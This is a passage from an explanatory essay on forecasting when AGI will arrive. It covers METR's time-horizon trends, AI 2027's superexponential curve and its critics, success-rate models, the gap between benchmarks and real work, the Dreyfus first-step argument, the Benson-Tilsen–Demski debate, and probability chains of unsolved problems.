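The starting value is the weak point, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, the 50% dates above are one doubling time too late.

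METR released an updated plot on 20 November 2026 that included much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. In the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities kept growing exponentially, but that models were still weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

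Some forecasters estimate horizons from other benchmark scores. Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon roughly doubles with each five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Todd used Anthropic's internal version of such an index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is a reasonable guess, but it can't confirm that the trend has continued, because it assumes that horizons still rise with the index as they did on shorter tasks.

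The recent rate may not last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, compared with about threefold a year before. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers can increase RL compute very quickly only while it is a small part of their spending. If this is right, the 89-day doubling time reflects a temporary boost, and the lower rows of the table are better guides to future growth.

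### A curve that bends upward

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, made this kind of extrapolation famous. The group later called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic wrote the accompanying timelines forecast, which predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive. This is an AI that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers.

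One of their two methods extends the trend in METR's 80% horizon until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. They had to judge how long that is, how fast horizons are growing, and how much AI will speed up its own development. They gave each of these a range and ran a simulation that drew values from the ranges. Their other method, called benchmarks and gaps, estimates the time needed to overcome specific obstacles.

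They also gave substantial weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is close to the forecast's own starting point. The next doubling takes 4.05 months, the one after that 3.65, and so on. However many doublings one adds, the total never exceeds

4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

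The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months. Counting from March 2025, that is the end of 2028.

| Start and target | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to a 167-hour month | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 minutes to a 2,000-hour year | 58 months | 34 months |
| 0.9 seconds to a 167-hour month | 87 months | 39 months |

The last row starts from a horizon a thousand times shorter, which adds 45 months to the wait with a constant doubling time but only 11 months with the bent curve.

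In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), the pseudonymous writer titotal objected that AI 2027's curve gives an early date almost regardless of how capable today's systems are. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve, which titotal thought AI 2027 did little to justify. The curve also fits the horizons of earlier models poorly when extended backwards.

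Lifland accepted several of the corrections and revised the model but defended the upward bend. He argued that an AI that can do any task a person can, however long, has no finite time horizon, so the horizon has to go to infinity at some point if AGI arrives. He also expected later doublings to be easier, because someone who can do a one-week project needs few new skills to do a two-week one.

This is a good argument that the curve must bend eventually. It doesn't show when the bend starts or how sharp it is, yet the 10% figure sets a specific value for both. The horizon could follow a straight line for another decade and then rise sharply when someone solves continual learning.

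The data don't settle whether the trend bends upward. Kwa and colleagues found that a constant doubling time fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. This supports titotal, but doubling times since 2024 have been less than half the long-run average, as someone who expects an upward bend would predict.

tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, thought in August 2025 that GPT-5 was strong evidence against the bent curve. The superexponential line reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25 minutes. Opus 4.5 didn't do much better, at 27 minutes. Then Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026, only months behind the line, though on METR's newer tasks and near the limit of what they can measure. Anyone who had rejected the curve at the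 end of 2025 would have been rejecting it just before its best result.

The forecast also depends on AI speeding up AI research, for which there is now some evidence. Naam reports that METR examined Anthropic's records and found that the company's internal capability index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it, so AI's share is still unclear.

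### From half the time to almost every time

Few employers would give a month's work to someone who fails half the time. To predict how long a task AI agents can complete at higher success rates, Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). The model assumes that every step has to succeed, as in the earlier 50-step example, and that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human.

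If that failure rate is λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t is

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Since the chance is one half when t equals the 50% horizon H, λ must be ln 2 / H, and the formula becomes

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

H works like the half-life of a radioactive material. A task twice as long as H has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has 12.5%. To find the 80% horizon, set S(t) to 0.8 and solve for t:

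t = H × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32H

The same calculation gives a 90% horizon of 0.15H and a 99% horizon of about H/69. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of a little over five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

The prediction matches METR's results poorly. On METR's original tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09 rather than the predicted 0.32. For GPT-5, tdko quotes horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18.

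Opus 4.5's success rate therefore falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate would predict, with more failures on short tasks and fewer on long ones. In METR's formula, a ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a β of about 0.58. With that β, Opus 4.5 would have a 23% chance of succeeding on tasks eight times as long as its horizon, or roughly 39 hours, compared with 0.4% in Ord's model. The 23% is only a rough estimate because METR has few tasks of that length, but the difference is large.

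The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for AI. If failures were random, GPT-5 would succeed on about half of its attempts at each task near its horizon. But METR found that among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can flatten the curve even if Ord is right about each task. Suppose half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. The combined 50% horizon is 3 hours 14 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 41 minutes, or 0.21 times as long. The hard tasks account for most failures at short lengths and the easy tasks for most successes at long lengths.

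A model that fails at random can improve by checking its work and trying again, but more attempts won't help a model that always fails on a third of the tasks, because it lacks something those tasks need. This fits Bouchard's view that models are missing abilities, but it doesn't show that those abilities require new research, because newer models have completed many tasks that older ones always failed.

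The ratio also determines how long users wait for reliability. If the ratio is 0.32, the 80% horizon reaches a given length 1.6 doublings after the 50% horizon, or about six and a half months later if horizons double every four months. If the ratio is 0.09, the delay is 3.4 doublings, or nearly 14 months.

METR says the trends in 50% and 80% time horizons have been very similar, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. The 50% and 80% trends can differ over shorter periods. For example, the 50% horizon more than doubled between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon grew by two minutes.

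### From clean tasks to real work

METR can only score an agent automatically if the task has a clear goal and a result that a program can check. Most jobs involve other people, incomplete instructions and results that are a matter of opinion. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether mistakes are irreversible and whether the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks, even after accounting for task length, but they improved over time at about the same rate on both messier and cleaner tasks. However, none of the tasks was very messy, with the highest score being 8 out of 16.

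Code that passes its tests may still not be ready to use. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. It passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but METR's reviewers found that none of its code could have been accepted by a project as it stood. The model often got the main function right but neglected documentation, further tests or code quality.

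The gap was smaller with later models. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports another METR study, in which software project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. They rejected about half, for reasons such as poor code quality and ignoring the project's conventions. The study shows that passing tests overstates success, but the agents might have fixed the problems if they could have revised their work after feedback, as human contributors do.

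METR has also measured whether AI saves people time. In a randomised trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

This seems to conflict with models' ability, even then, to do hour-long tasks half the time. But these developers knew their projects far better than the newcomers whose times define METR's horizons. They also had high standards for code and spent time checking and correcting the tools' output.

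METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presented new data with a different result. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the margin of error included no effect. The measured benefit was probably too small, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Their reluctance to work without AI also made a fair comparison very hard to run.

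Open-ended research is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. According to Newsroom America's report on METR's November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Two papers are a small sample, and METR's staff may be demanding judges, but in both cases the models struggled to decide what was worth doing and to judge whether they had done it well.

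Evidence has also come from inside AI companies since September 2026. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

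Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. This is higher than OpenAI's own figure because he allows for unclear requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. His figure for Google is nine minutes. When he converts the models' capability-index scores into METR-style 80% horizons, the results are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

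Part of this gap was predictable. Naam notes that METR's horizons could be as much as ten times too long for experts in the work. If familiarity with the work accounts for the full factor of ten, messiness and everything else account for another factor of three or four.

### Whether real work improves at the same rate

People who rely on METR's trend reply that if real work is harder than the benchmark by a constant factor, the gap delays the forecast date by a fixed amount and leaves the doubling time unchanged. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, which take 15 months at an 89-day doubling time, 20 months at a four-month doubling time and 33 months at a 196-day doubling time. Naam accepts this reasoning and points out that even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings. But he argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026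 than the extrapolations predicted.

Other benchmarks support the reply. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, though the horizons differed widely between fields. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's method to unusual machine-learning problems, using a language model's estimates of how long people would need. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, several times METR's values, but the doubling time was 4.8 months. These comparisons show that the rate carries over from one kind of clean task to another. They are weak evidence about messy work, because a computer can score most of these tasks too.

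OpenAI's figures are a better test. In March 2026, agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. By October, they completed 35% of the longer tasks, a higher rate than they had achieved on the shorter ones in March. The longer tasks take about twice as long, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months.

Fitting a METR-style curve to these four percentages gives a rough time horizon for each success rate. The calculation below treats tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of their ranges.

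| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 hour 34 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes | 4 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At a 50% success rate, agents have improved nearly as fast on real research tasks at OpenAI as on METR's benchmark, but at 80% they have improved far more slowly. Both Naam and the people he criticises can therefore cite this data to support their views. The 80% row is the least certain because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the four figures, though it is close to Naam's estimate. Researchers may also have changed the types of task they give agents over these months, which would affect every row.

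Requests that are too vague or too broken for anyone to complete may be lowering the 80% horizon. If they make up 15% of all requests, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but nobody knows the true share of impossible requests, and a small error in estimating it changes the 80% horizon a great deal.

The right row to use depends on how people will use the agents. If results are quick to check, a company can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that works, so the 50% horizon is a fair guide to how useful the agent is. Replacing the person altogether requires a success rate of 80% or much higher. OpenAI's 80% horizons would take more than 14 years to grow from 16 minutes to a working month if they kept doubling every 19 months, but less than four years if they doubled every five months.

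Seven months of data can't support a 14-year forecast. METR's 80% time horizon was almost flat between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, then rose about ninefold with Claude Mythos Preview a few months later.

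## Whether early success shows that the goal is getting closer

People who forecast AGI from loss curves, benchmark totals or time horizons assume that it lies farther along a line that today's systems are already on. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued for decades that AI researchers had no right to assume this. In 2012 he described their mistake as the belief that they had been "inching along a continuum" towards AI ever since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus called the mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel.

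In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the argument to deep learning. She pointed out that people had hailed IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution and GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. When people see a machine do something amazing in one narrow area, she wrote, they often assume that the whole field is that much closer to general AI. This is partly because people judge a task's difficulty by how hard it is for them. Computers mastered chess long before they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around, so how hard people find a task is a poor guide to what machines will manage next.

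The monkey comparison is useful even when taken literally, because height is the right thing to measure. A monkey that climbs 50 metres instead of 25 has doubled its record and needs only 23 more doublings to reach the moon, but the tallest trees stop at a little over 100 metres. People eventually reached the moon because balloons, aeroplanes and rockets each went higher than the previous method could. Alexander has this kind of progress in mind when he says that a replacement for LLMs would keep the trend going. The comparison is therefore a good objection to a forecast that one method will reach the goal, but a weaker objection to a forecast about the whole field.

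### What the argument proves

The argument has four premises:

1. An AI method succeeds at some tasks that seem to require intelligence.
2. It may succeed because of something those tasks share, such as clear rules or plentiful examples, which the remaining tasks lack.
3. If so, the method could stop improving well short of AGI.
4. The successes so far can't rule this out, because they all come from tasks that the method suits.

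Early success therefore doesn't prove that the same method will reach AGI. Anyone who is certain of AGI because AI has improved so much should be less certain.

It doesn't follow that early success is no evidence. That would require another premise, that a method which leads nowhere would have been just as likely to succeed at the early tasks. Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this:

odds after the success = odds before × P(success if the method leads to AGI) / P(success if it is a dead end)

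Suppose a forecaster gives a method a 10% chance of leading to AGI, and any method that does lead there is certain to pass some early test.

| Chance that a dead-end method passes the test | Forecaster's estimate after the method passes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 5% | 69% |

Monkeys can climb trees whether or not they will ever build rockets, so climbing a tree doesn't show that they are getting closer to building one. People disagree about whether AI's early successes are like this.

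Early success is strong evidence that the goal is getting closer when dead-end methods rarely achieve the same success. A task the designers never planned for is a better test than one they built the system around, and a task that critics had said was beyond the method is better still. How quickly the required resources grow as tasks get harder also matters. The most admired AI programs from around 1970 did badly by these standards.

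### Programs that worked only in small worlds

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988), a history of AI's first thirty years, describes the programs that MIT researchers led by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote in the decade after 1965. The programs worked in "microworlds", small domains isolated from everything outside them. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU obeyed commands, given in limited English, about a simplified world of blocks. Other programs solved analogy problems or learned concepts from examples. The researchers hoped to make the microworlds more realistic and combine them until they approached an understanding of the real world.

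They never managed it. The mathematician James Lighthill, who reviewed the field for the British government in the early 1970s, partly blamed a "combinatorial explosion", meaning that the number of ways to combine items in a program's store of knowledge grows far faster than the store itself. Planning has the same problem. If a program can take any of ten actions at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans and 10 billion possible ten-step plans. A computer ten times faster can search plans only one step longer in the same time. If computers double in speed every two years, it takes between six and seven years to gain each extra step.

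Forecasters can check for a combinatorial explosion, because it would make exponential growth in computing power produce only linear growth in the length of the tasks a program can do. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, so the explosion Lighthill described doesn't seem to limit language models, at least on the kinds of task METR uses.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that a business or a theatre is not a larger version of the blocks world, because what people do there makes sense only against a background of ordinary human concerns. To put a block where a baby can't reach it, for example, a program would need to take account of how babies behave, and adding more blocks wouldn't help. Winograd eventually lost faith in AI. Minsky predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, but five years later he told a reporter that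 it was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

Yet critics raised the same objection to neural networks, and in that case it misled people. In 1969 Minsky and Papert wrote that perceptrons, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural networks, usually did well on very simple problems but got worse very rapidly as the tasks got harder. They also showed that a network with one layer could not tell something as basic as whether an image contains an odd or even number of active points, unless the network was absurdly large. Their proofs didn't cover networks with more layers, but they guessed that adding layers would be "sterile". By 1970 only a few underfunded groups still worked on neural networks.

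Today's language models descend from that abandoned approach. Deep networks took off around 2010, which Mitchell attributes to huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Critics had dismissed the early successes of two research programmes for the same reason, and one of them later produced ChatGPT. Anyone who wrote off both in 1970 would have looked right for about forty years, but couldn't have worked out from the first-step argument alone which one to keep watching.

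### Broader data in place of more rules

Dario Amodei worked on the first GPT models at OpenAI before he ran Anthropic, and his account of them in the interview with Patel offers a modern contrast to the microworlds. He recalls that GPT-1 was trained on roughly a billion words, mostly fiction, and that getting better at predicting this text didn't help it much with other kinds. For GPT-2, the researchers collected web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and the model started to generalise from this much broader text. Amodei remembers typing in a list of house sizes and prices, which the model continued by doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem.

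Somebody had to write rules that covered two microworlds to connect them, whereas OpenAI only had to put fiction and text about house prices into the same training set and run the same method. The designers also hadn't planned for the house-price regression, so it is better evidence than SHRDLU's success with blocks that the goal is getting closer.

This is still only one case, and Amodei's company depends on it happening again. A broad training set can also make a model look as if it generalises, because tasks that would have been unfamiliar are now close to something in the data. Amodei expects RL to repeat the pattern, with companies starting on mathematics contests, then adding code and many other tasks until the model can handle tasks it never trained on. Patel asked why companies build so many separate exercises to teach models to use particular office programs if a model that learns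 on the fly is about to arrive. Amodei replied that the exercises are meant to produce generalisation, as training on web pages was, and that Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill.

Amodei was less sure about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%, and these tasks were his one fundamental doubt, though a small one. Patel took this as a sign that Amodei didn't fully believe the models generalise, since people improve at tasks whether or not anyone can check the results. Amodei answered that models already generalise a good deal from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. But he gave no measurements, and METR's finding that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding suggests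 that this generalisation is far from complete.

### What became of common sense

Dreyfus thought that the early programs stalled because they lacked common sense, and he was right about those programs. Minsky had hoped that cataloguing a few hundred thousand facts would supply it, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that common sense might not consist of facts. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years learns to recognise typical cases and respond to them without learning any theory of liquids. The expert systems of the 1980s had the same problem. They applied rules supplied by human specialists, who relied on background knowledge they weren't aware of and so left out of the rules, and the systems failed in unfamiliar situations.

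In 2021 Mitchell still described common sense as an umbrella term for whatever AI lacked. She wrote that nobody knew how to give a machine the basic grasp of space, time, cause and other living things that infants have. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025) is a long written debate with Abram Demski, another researcher worried about the dangers of AI. Demski says in it that language models had nearly perfect scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday physical intuition, but were slower to master it than their other abilities would suggest.

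High scores don't prove that the models have common sense. Mitchell warns that researchers name benchmarks after the skill they hope to test, and that machines can score well on many of them by learning statistical shortcuts. But a program that can talk sensibly about almost any everyday subject is far beyond anything Minsky's group could build.

Dreyfus's diagnosis has held up well, since nobody has written common sense down as rules. Researchers got around the problem by letting networks learn from text. A forecaster in 1988 who predicted that nobody would ever write down all of common sense would have been right so far, but that prediction would have been a very poor guide to when people could hold a conversation with a computer.

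### What justifies the induction

Benson-Tilsen wanted to know why some people were so confident that AGI was coming soon. He understood Demski to give about a 50% chance of AI that could rapidly improve itself without limit by 2029, though elsewhere in the debate the figure is 60% by 2030. Demski was forecasting superintelligence, which can do almost anything better than people can. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the AI companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%, and in the comments he gave his overall estimate as about 0.5% to 1%.

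He reconstructed the case for short timelines as an induction from AI systems' continued success at new tasks. Even if today's systems do much worse on truly novel tasks, the argument goes, current research will soon produce systems that succeed on those too. He asked what justifies this inference, and insisted that "obviously" was not an answer.

He used "novel work" in a fairly specific sense. He calls an idea "originary" for someone who arrived at it independently rather than copying it, even if others had it before. He thinks children mostly form the concept of a chair for themselves and then learn the word. Language models get the concept from text that people have already written. He believes general intelligence probably needs several ideas about algorithms that evolution found through an enormous search and that researchers mostly don't have. Nobody knows how long finding them will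 take, so he spreads his forecast over a long period.

Demski first argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped around the human level. He compared GPT-2 to a middle-school pupil, GPT-3 to a high-school pupil and GPT-4 to an undergraduate. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the models learn from what humans write, so a halt in the human range would be no coincidence. Demski agreed that this refuted his argument as stated.

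His better argument was that companies keep changing how they train models, and each change has raised the limit on what models can do. Pre-training alone can make a model about as good as the text people can write. In 2022 OpenAI added training on human ratings for ChatGPT, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as a better answer. In 2024 it introduced reasoning models, which learn from problems with checkable answers, so the limit became whatever a computer can check. People can set tests that no human could pass, so this limit could be far above human ability.

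Benson-Tilsen replied with a story in which someone notices that carriages have gone from one horse to two, then four, then eight, and concludes that a horse-drawn carriage will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become much more powerful, but only after people had invented several things to use instead of horses. He expects AI to keep improving too, but through new ideas, and nobody can tell from the current trend when those will arrive. He also thinks the recent burst of progress came from absorbing what humans had already written, a source that companies have now largely used up.

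Demski's other main evidence concerned how much data the models need. Benson-Tilsen had listed their need for enormous amounts of text as a sign that they lack something basic. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. By adjusting the design and training on the same text repeatedly, they have reached roughly the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen asked why he should care about a much weaker model. Demski answered that if the design itself were the obstacle, even GPT-2's level should have been out of reach, and that these projects had small budgets. The results weaken the claim of a built-in limit, but they are little evidence about whether models can produce novel ideas, because GPT-2 was never good at that.

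Benson-Tilsen also thinks that people have drawn only half the lesson from language models. In his view, they saw that the models were more general than expected, but overlooked that conversation and exam questions need less general intelligence than expected. Many people would once have put fluent conversation in the bottom row of the table above, as something a dead-end method would almost never achieve, but he would move it up. Demski partly agreed. He had expected such fluency to come with much more real understanding, but he thought the understanding might come later, since the first aeroplanes and cars were also crude.

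### Obstacles that nobody has listed

Mateusz, who had attended an earlier video call between Benson-Tilsen and Demski, compared their argument to a game of whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen would name a shortcoming, Demski would suggest a fix, and this could go on indefinitely. At some point, Mateusz said, Demski ought to expect shortcomings that nobody had thought of yet. A confident forecast would then require understanding intelligence well enough to deal with all of them in advance.

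Demski replied that Mateusz had borrowed the comparison from AI safety, where the first missed problem could kill everyone, but researchers trying to make AI more capable can fail and try again as often as they like. Demski added that these researchers don't have to fix everything themselves. If AI becomes good enough at AI research, it can help with the remaining problems, even while it is still worse than people at many other things.

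In the comments, Mateusz answered that unlimited retries show only that researchers will get there eventually, whereas Demski had given a 60% probability for 2030. This is a good reply, because even easy obstacles can together make a deadline hard to meet. If there are ten obstacles and researchers have a 90% chance of clearing each one in time, their chance of clearing them all is 35%, assuming the obstacles are independent. They may not be, since one discovery might remove several at once. Some commenters thought most of the obstacles came from the lack of continual learning. Benson-Tilsen rejected this as another case of people saying "we just need X" without showing that X would be enough.

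Demski then tried to forecast the next few years step by step. He expected larger models, better use of tools and longer inputs, and he noticed that major changes in training had come only about once every two years. At that rate, there would be time for one or two more before AI assistants could speed up the research much. Either those would have to be enough, or scaling alone would have to work before the money ran out around 2028. He wasn't sure this was plausible, and he lowered his estimate from 50% to about 30%.

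The drop is less impressive than it looks, because Demski had said at the start that his forecasts depend heavily on whom he has been talking to. His median was decades away after conversations with Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo. Earlier in the debate, he gave a more useful estimate, which was that superintelligence would have no more than a 10% chance if the only change by July 2030 were training runs 568 times larger. Most of his forecast therefore depends on new methods arriving in time, and he can't predict when they will from the growth of existing models.

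By the end, Benson-Tilsen still couldn't see how to get even to 30%. He said that people who are trying to build the first bridge are much more likely to end up with one, but that he would want to see the essential parts already working before predicting that they will finish within a few years. Demski's last argument was that new ideas might not be the bottleneck. A professor's vision for an AI system can take thirty years of graduate students' work to build. If AI cut this to a few weeks, researchers could try every idea they already have, and AI that writes reliable code without being creative might be enough for that.

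### Novel work in 2026

During the debate, Benson-Tilsen listed some things that language models probably wouldn't do in the next few years. One was to match the models of the time with 300 times less training data, though he later thought he should have said 1,000 or 3,000 times less. He also doubted that they would do insightful science on their own, or come up with many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as human ones. Demski expected the models of 2027 to do many of the things that make a smart PhD student interesting.

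His side can point to the sudden rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026, since that benchmark puts models in unfamiliar environments. Demski had asked whether such a benchmark could test Benson-Tilsen's view. Benson-Tilsen answered that benchmarks generally consist of short, similar tasks with a clear measure of success, so they miss most of what he means by general intelligence. Demski worried about this kind of reply because it is easy to keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't do yet.

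The evidence from research is better for Benson-Tilsen, because the models that METR and Kirgis et al. tested on open-ended research did poorly at deciding what was worth doing. However, agents that are good at engineering but poor at judging ideas also roughly fit Demski's last argument, in which people supply the ideas and AI carries them out.

Mathematics can provide a clearer test of their views. If an AI system correctly proves something that no human has proved, it can't have copied a human proof, so each such result supports Demski's claim that checkable problems can take a model past the work it learned from. But Benson-Tilsen's prediction is about concepts, and even a very hard proof may only combine techniques that mathematicians already had. The evidence would count clearly against him only if the system introduced its own concepts and mathematicians chose to use them elsewhere.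 Mathematicians may take years to decide whether a new concept is worth using, so this evidence will come well after the proofs.

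## Forecasting from a list of unsolved problems

Benson-Tilsen and Demski argued at length about what language models lack without settling on a list. Other forecasters start by listing the research problems that researchers must solve before AGI is possible, then estimate a date for each solution and take the latest date. If researchers make AI reliable in 2029 but don't solve continual learning until 2034, AGI can't arrive before 2034, however fast benchmark scores rise.

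Forecasting from a list of unsolved problems lets anyone who disagrees say which item or date they reject. But the forecaster also has to judge how the problems are related and whether AGI needs a solution to each of them, and both judgments are easy to get wrong.

### How six likely solutions make an unlikely forecast

Taking the latest date works if the dates are certain. If they are only probabilities, the forecaster has to combine them. When the problems are independent, so that progress on one is no guide to progress on the others, the chance of having solved all of them by year t is the product of the separate chances:

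P(t) = p₁(t) × p₂(t) × ... × pₙ(t)

Suppose AGI requires solving six problems, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance of being solved by 2040. The chance of solving all six by then is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%, so the forecaster should consider AGI by 2040 very unlikely even though they think each problem will probably be solved.

Median dates are misleading for the same reason. If each of the six problems has a median of 2035, the latest median is also 2035, but the chance of solving all six by then is only 1.6%. The median for AGI is the year by which each problem has an 89% chance of being solved, which could be much later.

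AI research problems are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same discoveries, money and computers help with many of them. If all six problems depended entirely on a single discovery, the chance of solving all six would be 60%. A case between full independence and full dependence is more realistic. Suppose research is equally likely to go well, which gives each problem a 90% chance of being solved, or badly, which gives each a 30% chance. Each problem still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of solving all six is 27%.

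| How the six problems are related | Chance of solving all six |
|---|---|
| Independent | 4.7% |
| Research goes well for all or badly for all | 27% |
| One discovery solves all or none | 60% |

Every row uses a 60% estimate for each problem, so how the problems are related matters more than any single problem. If they are independent, becoming certain that researchers will solve one of them raises the probability of solving them all from only 4.7% to 7.8%.

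### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied the probabilities of a longer chain of steps. They wrote it for a contest held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already working on a large scale by 2043. That is much harder than matching a competent person at intellectual work, because it also requires good robots, low running costs and enough chips to serve the whole economy.

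| Step by 2043 | Chance if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
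| AI doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The lowest figure is for cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and they give an 80% chance that AGI needs between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They also estimate that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and that hardware will improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. Cheap AGI would then depend mostly on software that needs far less computation than the brain.

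Only the first two steps are research problems of the kind Bouchard lists, and together they have a 24% chance of success. Someone who wants to know when AI will do intellectual work at any price can skip the steps on cost, robots and production. Multiplying that 24% by the 38% chance of avoiding all five derailments gives about 9%. This figure is rough, because some of the later estimates assume that the skipped steps have succeeded, but it shows how much of the pessimism comes from including those steps in the definition.

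Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a product of ten probabilities will almost always be low. For the product to reach 10%, ten equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 79%. They consider two ways such a framework could be unfair: it might leave out alternative routes to the goal, or it might use the probability of each event on its own instead of its probability once the earlier steps have succeeded.

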